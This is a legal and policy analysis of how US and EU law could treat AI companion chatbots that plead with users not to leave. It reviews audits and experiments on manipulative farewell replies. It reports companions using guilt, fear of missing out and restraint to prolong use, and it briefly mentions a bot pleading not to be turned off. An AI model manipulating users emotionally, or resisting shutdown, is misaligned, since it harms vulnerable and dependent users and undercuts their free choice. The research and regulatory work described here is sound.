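The company could easily weaken both arguments by telling adults that the plea makes some people dependent and offering an obvious switch to turn it off. An adult who read the warning and left the plea on would have made an informed choice, at least if the warning came before they were dependent. The FTC would then find it much harder to call the harm unavoidable, although it could still argue that a user who is already dependent cannot make good use of the switch.

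The argument that users can reasonably avoid the harm is weaker for minors. The statute doesn't mention them, but the 1980 statement lists undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers" among the practices that block free choice. The FTC's example is the sale of fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. It banned those advertisements entirely, partly because it doubted that fuller disclosure would protect the patients. A notice that a companion is software may also do little to protect a 13-year-old who believes the companion will be lonely without them.

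The company would probably answer that parents can delete the app. That might be persuasive for a purchase that appears on a parent's bill, but it is less so for private conversations at midnight that a parent may know nothing about. The bar that Congress imposed after the children's advertising affair should not stop such a case either. Beales describes the bar as covering new rules that restrict advertising, and an action against one company's farewell plea is not a rule.

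### Benefits, and users who enjoy the product

Most companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey said that talking with AI at least sometimes makes them feel better. A company would cite answers like these, but they reflect the benefits of the whole conversation. Under the statute, the relevant benefits are those of the "act or practice", which here is the companion's plea for the user to stay. Users could keep the companion, including its memory and jokes, without that plea.

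The plea may have some value, since some people enjoy melodrama and a lonely person may like to feel missed. The extra minutes users spend after the plea don't show whether they value it, because people stay out of guilt as well as pleasure. Explaining the plea to users and counting how many choose to have it would be more informative.

Profit to the company doesn't count as a benefit to consumers. Beales noted that in a case about hidden fees, only the defendant gained. The company could reply that the plea raises revenue that keeps the app free, which does help consumers. It would then have to show how much of the app's revenue depends on the plea.

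Suppose, again with an invented figure, that dependence does each of the 10,000 users harm equivalent to losing $1,000. The total harm would be $10 million, and the other 990,000 users would have to gain about $10 each from the plea for the benefits to match it. That seems a lot for a message that most of them didn't ask for. If the harm were only $100 per person, they would have to gain about $1 each, and the company's claim would be easier to believe.

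The FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including any effect on innovation. Removing one kind of reply would impose little burden. Requiring the company to make its chatbot less warm in general would burden users much more, and that could easily outweigh the benefits.

The FTC's case against the invented app is therefore strongest on benefits. It is weakest on injury if the evidence shows only emotional dependence, because the 1980 statement and the LabMD ruling both make that harder to prove as an injury. Evidence of illness or financial loss would make injury much easier to prove, and for adults the hardest question would then be whether they could have avoided it.

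If the FTC won a first case about a farewell plea, the result would normally be mostly an order to stop. The penalties in the U.S. Code apply to companies that violate an existing order or knowingly break a rule. They can also apply to a company that knowingly repeats a practice the FTC has already condemned in an order against someone else, so a first case would put other companies on notice.

### State laws that ask for less

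State consumer protection law is sometimes easier to use. North Carolina's courts kept asking whether a practice is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, a test much like the one the FTC dropped in 1980. Sawchak (2012) complains that courts usually cannot explain why a practice does or does not fit these adjectives, which makes outcomes unpredictable. Sawchak proposes importing the federal requirement that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury.

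Without that requirement, the invented company could not defeat a claim simply by pointing out that users could press the close button. But judges might disagree about whether making lonely people feel guilty for going to bed is oppressive or merely tasteless, and the list would give them no way to settle it.

Some states also prohibit unconscionable practices, roughly those that involve extreme exploitation of a consumer. The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act covers conduct that harms consumers by taking grossly unfair advantage of their lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity. It does not separately require that the harm be hard to avoid or outweigh the benefits. It also lets consumers recover damages for mental anguish, an injury the federal test ordinarily excludes, if the company acted knowingly.

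A plea aimed at users the company knows to be dependent could plausibly meet that definition, but the same plea shown to everyone is harder to call grossly unfair. The Texas law also defines consumers as people who buy or lease goods or services, or seek to, which could exclude people who use only a free version of the app.

A legislature can also skip the general test, as Washington did for breaches of its chatbot law.

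### The FTC's position in 2025 and 2026

Atleson, then an FTC attorney, suggested in *Succor Borne Every Minute* that the agency might object to a plea much like the invented one. Atleson warned companies not to exploit people's attachments to chatbots to sell them more services, and wrote that a bot should not plead "not to be turned off" when a customer tries to cancel. This was guidance on a business blog rather than a ruling, and it concerned payments and cancellations more than ordinary goodbyes.

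The FTC's current leadership has been more cautious about applying the unfairness test to AI. In December 2025 the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) said the original complaint had not alleged enough facts to show that injury was likely and had ignored the "obvious countervailing benefits" of AI. Mufarrige, who directs the agency's consumer protection bureau, also said that its study of companion chatbots used by children and teenagers must balance innovation against potential harm.

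Rytr is not a close match for a companion app. The objection in Rytr was that other people might misuse a general tool, whereas the invented company shows the plea to its own users, and the harm has already happened. But a company would certainly quote the remark about benefits. If the benefits of AI as a whole count in favour of each thing a chatbot does, almost no single feature could fail the test. That reading is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the practice itself to be weighed.

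The tone changed somewhat later in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at a Reuters event in September that existing law should come before new statutes, and that companies should not use human-sounding language about their AI agents to escape liability. His remarks were about agents that carry out tasks, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that blamed its chatbot for a plea. The FTC has also reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, but it concerns the control of their agents and their handling of data, not emotional harm.

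Critics have revived the "national nanny" charge, though so far against other targets. The Techdirt article attacks a policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026, under which AI developers could be guilty of deception if they steer a chatbot's answers away from accuracy without telling users. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the FTC warns in the proposal that companies run the same risk if they steer outputs to comply with state AI laws. A farewell plea has little to do with accuracy, so a company that removes one to comply with Washington's or Oregon's law probably doesn't run that risk.

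Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, similarly criticizes legislatures, which had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. Ambrose warns against "moral panic" and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

The charge of paternalism would be fair if the FTC declared it unhealthy to love a chatbot. The agency would then be repeating its mistake of 1978, when it relied on its own view of what was immoral. The charge is weaker when 1,000 users are sick, only the company could measure the risk, and hardly anyone would miss the feature. It is strongest when an adult understands the risk and wants the plea anyway, but the unfairness test already protects that choice because it covers only injuries that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

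## Applying the European tests for distorted behaviour

The main European test for unfair business practices is whether a practice distorts consumers' decisions or is likely to. The test comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 European Union law on dealings between businesses and consumers, and does not require an injury. An authority pursuing the invented app would therefore not have to argue, as the FTC would, that dependence is a substantial injury. But it would have to identify a decision and show that the plea was at least likely to change it.

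### Professional diligence and undue influence

The directive blacklists some practices as always unfair, forbids misleading and aggressive practices, and applies a general test to everything else. Two blacklisted practices resemble the plea: telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy, and giving them the impression that they cannot leave the premises until they sign a contract. Both concern sales, though, and a court is unlikely to extend an automatic ban to a bedtime chat.

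Under the general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of "professional diligence" and materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour or is likely to do so. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, judged by honest market practice or good faith. The company could not defend the plea just by showing that its competitors do the same, because a common practice may still be dishonest. But it is unclear what honesty requires of a simulated friend. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on European platform law, wants the law to state that exploiting "digital asymmetry" or "digital vulnerability" breaches professional diligence.

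A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and thereby leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An app that keeps people up late with a better story changes their decisions without impairing their ability to make informed ones.

A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair consumers' freedom of choice, and so leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without a threat of force. In Orange Polska (C-628/17), a 2019 case about phone contracts that a courier brought to customers' homes, the Court of Justice held that asking for a signature on the spot was not aggressive in itself. It could become aggressive if the courier's conduct made customers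 uncomfortable or confused their thinking.

That reasoning suits the plea, which works by making it uncomfortable to leave. A position of power is harder to prove, at least on the user's first evening with the companion. It becomes more plausible after a year, when the company holds what the user has confided and the user may be attached to the companion.

Some lawyers think the directive is already strong enough. Esposito and Ferreira (2025), in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, argue that addictive interfaces should count as undue influence or fail the general test. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, agrees in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but says these designs spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments.

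### The average consumer and Compass Banca

Courts normally judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The app company would argue that an app's claim to be lonely would not make such a person lose sleep.

The Court of Justice weakened that defence in Compass Banca (C-646/22), decided in November 2024. An Italian lender had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Italian court that referred the case asked about "framing", the possibility that presenting the two products together made customers think they couldn't have one without the other. The Court of Justice kept the usual definition of the average consumer, but held that it allows for the possibility that cognitive biases impair such a person's decisions.

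Compass Banca doesn't make every appeal to a bias unlawful. The Court also held that selling the loan and the insurance together was not automatically aggressive, so an authority still has to show that the practice could distort decisions in the circumstances. In the case of the plea, an authority may argue that careful adults also feel guilty by reflex, if it has evidence. But the judgment concerned how financial products are presented, so applying it to guilt towards a companion would be a new step, though a fairly natural one.

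Some practices are likely to distort only the behaviour of a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could have foreseen this, courts instead judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. Teenagers are such a group. Lonely adults are harder to include because loneliness is not on the list. A person who becomes vulnerable through months of conversation may also not belong to any group that the company could have identified at the start.

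### Is staying in a conversation a "transactional decision"?

The practice must distort a transactional decision, meaning a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product. Spending money on a companion clearly qualifies. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a married man who spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend inside an app. Renewing a subscription because the companion begged would also qualify.

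Staying for another ten minutes is less obviously a transactional decision, because the user buys nothing. In Trento Sviluppo (C-281/12), the Court of Justice held in 2013 that entering a shop can be a transactional decision, since it is directly related to the decision to buy. The European Commission went further in its 2021 guidance on the directive and included decisions to continue using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed.

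So staying in a conversation probably counts as a transactional decision. However, the guidance does not bind courts, and the shop case concerned a step towards a purchase. The argument is strong for an app that shows advertisements, because each extra minute earns the company money, but weaker for a subscriber who has paid for the year and sees none. Article 3(3) of a proposed replacement for the directive would remove the doubt by making continued use of a service a transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, think this would consolidate the existing interpretation.

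### The AI Act, applied to the invented app

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, covers any decision, including those unrelated to money, but unlike the consumer directive it also requires significant harm. An authority must prove that the system used a forbidden technique, that the objective or effect was to distort behaviour, and that significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely. If the authority relies on the effect, it must also prove that the distortion occurred.

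The technique must be subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The plea is not subliminal, since users can read it. It is false, but it does not deceive a user who knows that software needs nobody. "Manipulative" is therefore the best description. The technique can be purposeful even if the company's language model came up with the plea. A report on companion chatbots, produced by the European consumer organisation BEUC with a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris, explains that the Commission's guidelines on Article 5 connect "purposefully" to the product's intended use rather than the developer's intention. The hypothetical app makes its plea at every goodbye, and the company can switch the plea on and off, so this element should be easy to prove.

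The authority can prove either an objective or an effect. An email in which a manager recommends the plea because it lengthens sessions would be evidence of the objective. Without such evidence, the authority needs evidence of the plea's effect.

The invented figures are not enough to prove distortion. They show how many users are dependent with and without the plea, but not what anyone decided after saying goodbye. The authority would need to know how many more people stay when the plea is on, and have some reason to think they stayed because guilt impaired their judgement rather than because they were enjoying themselves. Alternatively, it could point to a larger decision, such as relying on the companion instead of seeing friends, which is closer to the harm but harder to trace to one message.

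The harm can be psychological, and the guidelines give the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. Under them, harm can accumulate, and whether it is significant depends partly on how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the people affected are. But the guidelines treat it as lawful for a companion to have human-like features that make it more engaging, as long as it doesn't use manipulative practices likely to cause serious unhealthy attachment or other significant harm.

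On the invented figures, the plea makes 10,000 more users dependent. The company could again argue that harm is not "likely", because the extra risk to each user is small. That argument is weaker in Europe than in America, because Article 5(1)(a) expressly includes harm to a "group of persons", and some of a million users will almost certainly be harmed. The company has a better argument that the harm is not significant. Dependence that makes people ill is significant harm, but a court might not find significant harm if the 10,000 users had only come to prefer the app to their friends.

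The harm must also follow from the distorted decisions. One late evening harms hardly anyone, so the authority would have to show how repeated pleas led to dependence. If it had only the invented figures, its case would fail even if a judge accepted that dependence was serious enough, because the figures don't prove that the plea distorted any decision.

### Loneliness, and BEUC's demand

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, the authority must show that a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It must also prove that the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and that this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The provision does not require any particular technique. A plea that works on 13-year-olds because of their age could breach it.

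BEUC complains in its report that loneliness and grief fall outside this clause, although lonely people are the users companion apps most often target. This leaves a gap, though a lonely adult can still rely on Article 5(1)(a) if the app used a manipulative technique. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 5 was not designed for relationships between people and AI.

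The report also covers tests of Replika, Character.ai and Snapchat's My AI. Replika had strong guardrails but still fostered dependency. BEUC and the clinic conclude that the AI Act should recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation, even when there is no physical harm. No case has tested this question under the existing law. Italy's €5 million fine on Replika's owner, for instance, was based on data protection law.

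The guidelines already accept psychological harm, so part of the demand is for the law itself to confirm this. The more ambitious part would treat dependence as harm without evidence of further injury. That would make the case against the invented app much simpler, since the 10,000 would be enough to establish harm. It would also make the definition of dependence decisive. If the term covered anyone who would miss their companion, it would include people whom the app has only helped. A definition limited to harmful reliance would avoid most of that problem, though a court might still need to be persuaded that one fewer phone call to a sister each week is "significant".

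The European tests differ from the American one mainly in the importance they give to the user's decision:

| | American unfairness test | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (general test) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conduct** | Any business practice | Practice contrary to professional diligence | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique |
| **Distorted decision** | Not required | Transactional decision, actual or likely | Any decision; an objective of distortion is enough |
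| **Harm** | Substantial injury, actual or likely | Not required | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| **Could users avoid it?** | Injury must not be reasonably avoidable | No separate test | No separate test |
| **Benefits** | Must not outweigh the injury | No separate test | No separate test |

An adult's ability to close the app is therefore less of an obstacle in Europe. A company will still argue that a person who can leave so easily freely chose to stay, but the authority can answer with evidence about how people respond to the plea. It doesn't have to show that leaving was unreasonably difficult.

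### The Digital Services Act and TikTok

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, comes close to a general ban on manipulative design. Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. A platform can breach it even if no user buys anything or is injured.

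Article 25 may not apply to a stand-alone chatbot. It covers online platforms, which store information from their users and disseminate it to the public, and an app that sends private replies to one person at a time does not disseminate anything to the public. A service where users publish characters for others to chat with might qualify, at least for that part of the service. Even on a platform, Article 25 excludes practices that the consumer directive or data protection law already covers. The authority would therefore have to apply the consumer directive to a manipulative reply that affects a transactional decision.

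The Commission has used a different part of the same law against addictive design. Article 34 requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess the systemic risks their services create, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mention interface design that may "stimulate behavioural addictions", as DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) notes.

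On February 6, 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached these duties. *Beyond transparency the DSA takes on addictive design* describes this as the first time the EU had treated addictive design as a violation in its own right. The features at issue were infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). The Commission thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these features might harm users' physical and mental wellbeing.

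The Commission relied on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to questions, along with scientific research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and thought the parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. In its view, TikTok would have to change the basic design of the service.

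Under this approach, the Commission has to show that a foreseeable risk existed and that TikTok did too little to assess and reduce it, but it doesn't have to prove that infinite scroll injured any particular user. The same duty would require a company that runs an AI companion to examine late-night use before anyone had proved that the companion's plea caused dependence.

TikTok has the right to respond, and it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover only after a final decision. The news report *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (史, 2026), published on November 10, still mentioned only the preliminary finding. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is also examining Snapchat's design. That investigation is more relevant to companions because Snapchat contains My AI. BEUC's report puts Snap's EU audience at 94.7 million monthly users, well above the threshold. The invented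 app has 1,000,000 users in all, so it would be exempt even if it were a platform.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, aims to close several of these gaps. The regulation would repeal the 2005 directive and replace it with rules that apply directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal. The rules would apply twelve months after entering into force, so they cannot help anyone using a companion app in December 2026.

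Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It is not limited to platforms, so it would cover stand-alone chatbots. A company might argue that a chatbot's replies are content and that only the buttons around them are the interface. That distinction would be strange for a chatbot, because users leave by saying goodbye in the conversation itself, which makes the replies part of how they use the product.

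The proposal would also blacklist ten manipulative designs. According to the leaked draft that 史 describes, they include repeatedly asking users to reverse a decision and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. A companion that pleads several times after one goodbye might breach the ban on repeated requests. A single plea probably wouldn't, although the authority could still use Article 10's general prohibition.

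Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Fernandes and Palumbo point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and another on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts with "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions among the features in Article 17. The leaked draft described these AI interactions as ones that simulate a personal relationship to encourage users to continue.

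The main remedy for adults is the option to turn off attention-maximising features. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured letting consumers opt in.

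Whether the plea is on or off by default could matter more than whether users can change the setting. Suppose one in ten users of the invented app changes it, whatever the default, and these users face the same risk as everyone else. If the plea is on by default, 900,000 people still see it and about 9,000 of them become dependent because of it. If it is off by default, 100,000 people see it and about 1,000 of them become dependent because of it. In practice, the people most affected by the plea may be the least likely to switch it off.

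ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to the whole category of addictive design. It says no clinical evidence shows that such features cause addiction, and that a rule about "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. The objection has some force, since people can use something a lot because it is good, but it would be stronger against a ban. Adults who like a harmless feature can leave it on even if regulators wrongly classify it as addictive.

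An off switch should not excuse manipulation, and Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to say how Article 17 relates to the broader prohibitions. Otherwise, the hypothetical company might claim that anyone who disliked the plea could have turned it off.

The proposal may also help some vulnerable adults. Under it, vulnerability could arise from a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, as well as from disability, age or credulity. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition of personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, because exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness can also change how people respond to pressure. A recent bereavement would probably qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough.

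### Companions for minors under the KIDS Act

The EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal for children dated September 17, 2026, explicitly addresses emotional dependence. According to Roeingh, Article 14 would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would also have to assess the risks before launch, and all but the smallest companies would have to monitor them afterwards.

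An authority could act before children become dependent, without proving that any child made a distorted decision. But the company would have to predict which features turn attachment into dependence, and Roeingh doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish the two. A friendly reply may comfort one child and replace friends for another, and a 10-year-old may react differently from a 17-year-old.

The proposal therefore adds a design-based rule that is easier to check. By default, chatbots could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. Forgetting might weaken the child's bond with the chatbot, but it could be dangerous if the child had mentioned suicide the night before. The safety exception is meant for such cases. To use it, a company would have to keep some record of the child's most sensitive conversations, which the rule is partly meant to stop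 chatbots from accumulating.

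## Testing whether a chatbot's tactic changes behaviour

Under most of these laws, an authority that objects to a farewell plea needs evidence of what the plea does to users. First, an audit finds how often a chatbot uses the tactic. Then an experiment shows whether the tactic changes what people do, by using it on one randomly chosen group and not on another. The difference in outcome between the groups is the treatment effect. The authority needs both steps because a common tactic may have no effect, and a powerful one may not be used by any company.

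### The model: dark patterns in sign-up screens

The model for such experiments is Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), which predates today's companion chatbots. At the end of a privacy survey, the researchers told American adults that they had been enrolled in a data protection plan, with a monthly fee after a free trial. All of them could refuse, but the researchers randomly varied how hard that was. The control group could simply accept or decline. To refuse, the "mild" group had to click "Other options" and then state that they did not wish to protect their data. People in the "aggressive" group who still refused had to get through several more screens, some with countdown timers.

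In the control group, 11% accepted the plan, compared with 26% in the mild group and 42% in the aggressive group, according to Strahilevitz's 2022 slides for California's privacy regulator, also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. The treatment effects were 15 and 31 percentage points. But 11% of the aggressive group quit the survey. If those who quit count as refusals, acceptance falls to 25% in the mild group and 37% in the aggressive group. A test of a companion app needs the same correction, because people who delete the app in annoyance would otherwise be missing from the results.

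The mild version more than doubled acceptance without making people noticeably angrier, so complaints are a poor guide to which designs work. In a second experiment, with 3,777 people, a confusing double negative led a third of those who saw it to accept, and only half of them knew they had accepted. This is unusually good evidence of an impaired decision, and chatbot studies rarely have anything like it, because a user who stays to hear a secret knows they are staying.

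### Auditing the goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues applied the two steps to companion apps. They first measured how often people say goodbye by searching past conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". The share of conversations with a goodbye ranged from 11.5% on Flourish, a wellness companion, to 23.2% on Cleverbot, an early chatbot. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest, so a farewell tactic is most likely to reach people who have been talking for a while.

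For the audit, the researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers independently coded each reply. Their agreement was between 0.91 and 1 for each app, where 1 is perfect, and only the replies on which they agreed were analysed.

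They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- **Premature exit** (34% of manipulative replies): the user is leaving too soon.
- **Emotional neglect** (21%): leaving will hurt the companion.
- **Pressure to respond** (20%): the companion asks questions that demand an answer.
- **Fear of missing out** (16%): the user will miss something by going.
- **Restraint** (13%): the user cannot go without the companion's permission.
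- **Ignoring the goodbye** (3%): the companion carries on regardless.

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics. The invented app's plea is closest to emotional neglect.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish never did. The researchers had included it as a contrast because its owner is a public benefit corporation focused on wellbeing. The headline rate of 37% covers the 1,000 farewells to the other five apps, and including Flourish's 200 would lower it to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people go politely, but one app is not enough evidence that the profit motive explains the behaviour of the other five.

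The simulated users may have inflated the rate. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep asking follow-up questions, so the simulated users seemed keen to talk and then left after four exchanges. "You're leaving already?" is a fairly natural response to that. But such short chats would miss any tactic that an app reserves for established users. It is also unclear who is responsible for some of the replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create the characters on Character.ai, and one of them may have written a character to be possessive.

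### What the manipulative replies did

The experiments' final samples totalled 3,458 adults, slightly more than the 3,300 given in the paper's abstract. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye as instructed. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

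All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 other people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent after it | Seconds spent after it | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
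| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the companion's hint that it had one more thing to say. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after that hint, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. With an average as low as 0.23, at least three in four people must have sent nothing, so almost any reply that invites an answer will produce a large multiple. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 82 seconds. Emotional neglect, the closest match to the invented plea, added 26 seconds and less than one message.

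The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after saying goodbye, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one who reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough".

Participants also rated their feelings, and the researchers estimated how much of each tactic's effect each feeling explained. Anger helped to explain the additional messages under all five tactics, but not the additional time, which suggests that angry users sent short retorts. Curiosity explained why people stayed for the hint. Enjoyment explained none of the additional engagement, which makes it harder for a company to argue that users stayed because they were having fun. Guilt explained none of it either, which weakens the case for calling the plea a guilt trip. However, the researchers had doubted that guilt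 would develop in 15 minutes, and it might matter more after a year. These findings are weaker than the main result, because the researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings, and asked about feelings only after the conversation.

Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the hint with a neutral farewell after 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hint worked equally well after both, so this tactic doesn't seem to depend on an established bond.

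Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond all made people more inclined to quit. The hint, which kept people longest, did not, although participants rated it more manipulative than the neutral reply. Relying on complaints would therefore direct an enforcer towards the clumsiest tactics and away from the most effective one. But participants only stated their intentions about an imaginary app, and none had to decide whether to give up a real companion.

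The most serious weakness of the engagement experiments is that participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to leave. A reply that kept them in the conversation therefore didn't necessarily override a wish to go. They were also paid adults who had just started using the companion chatbot. Attached users might respond much more strongly, or might have learned to ignore dramatic replies.

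Under the American unfairness test, 82 seconds would count for almost nothing without evidence of further harm, because longer use isn't an injury in itself. In Europe, an authority could use the same result as evidence that a decision changed.

### The AI Accountability Lab's count of 276 dark patterns

An audit can also cover the whole app. *AI Companions* (2026), a July policy brief from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reports 276 dark patterns in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) explains how the group counted them. One researcher recorded a scripted tour of each app in November 2025, from creating an account to buying and cancelling a subscription. The whole team annotated the first round. For later rounds, two people annotated each app separately, then met to match their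 notes and record any disagreements.

Eighty-seven of the patterns concerned how the apps presented information, such as claims of "infinite" memory, and 100 concerned how they presented choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. The remaining 89 went into an open category for anything new, including Replika's "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away, and levels that users reach in their "relationship" with a character. Annotators disagreed about 12% of the open category, roughly twice the average rate, often over when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation.

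The group wanted the second annotator to catch what the first had missed, so it did not aim for full agreement. That approach suits a survey of what exists, but it is less suitable for litigation, where a company can challenge each item on a merged list. The total of 276 also depends partly on how many screens an app has, and it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user meets a pattern. Much of the list concerns prices and subscriptions rather than emotion. But when the researchers told the apps that they were leaving for good, most of the characters expressed sadness or asked for a reason, and Nomi's replied, "Wait, please don't go!"

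This audit did not measure users' reactions. The AI Accountability Lab accepts that the effects are hard to confirm, but argues that using known manipulative designs is sufficient evidence of the designer's intent. That is plausible for a tiny X, because somebody had to draw it, but much less convincing for a sad message that a language model may have composed by itself. Rauh and colleagues used a definition that counts a design as a dark pattern "regardless of designer intent", so the count alone can't establish intent.

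### Automated tests

A benchmark automates the audit by sending prompts to a language model and having a second model, the judge, label the replies. In an early example from 2025, the developers of DarkBench sent 660 prompts to 14 models and found at least one dark pattern in 48% of replies, according to *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026). Newer work covers longer conversations, as in *CogManip* (2026), and manipulation aimed at vulnerable users, as in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

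The judge also needs testing, which can be done by planting known examples. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of a tool that detects dark patterns in AI conversations, used 150 chatbot messages. Of these, 51 were scripted to contain a pattern, such as hollow flattery or a claim to remember the smell of bread, and 99 were neutral. Two human coders then checked whether they could see the patterns.

Google DeepMind has tested both how often a model manipulates people and whether the manipulation works. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments used Gemini 3 Pro, since succeeded by Gemini 4, to try to change participants' views about public policy, investments or food supplements, while a control group read cards with one-sided arguments. Some versions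 had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, while others had only the goal of persuading.

In the policy conversations, the judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and 8.8% from the model without them. Both versions changed people's minds more than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two. Participants were less likely to agree by the end of conversations that included appeals to guilt or fear. The appeals may not have caused this, since the model may have appealed to guilt with people who were already resisting.

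This is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of harm, since an enforcer who ranked apps by how often they used guilt might go after the wrong company. The study doesn't show that farewell pleas are harmless, because none of the participants had a relationship with the model and the researchers left studying companionship to future work.

Akbulut and colleagues also found higher rates of manipulative cues when simulated users replaced real ones, which is another reason to suspect that the 37% in the farewell audit is too high. Instructions alone raised the rate from 8.8% to 30.3%, so testing the model behind a companion app can't replace testing the app itself, because the company adds its own instructions, character and memory.

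### A protocol for the invented app

An enforcer could start its audit of the invented app with 600 conversations. Testers say goodbye in 400 of them and change the subject in the other 200, which serve as the control. If the companion is just as needy when nobody is leaving, the neediness is its general style rather than a response to departure. The testers should use both new accounts and accounts several weeks old. People should conduct a good share of the conversations, so that the enforcer can check whether simulated users get different replies.

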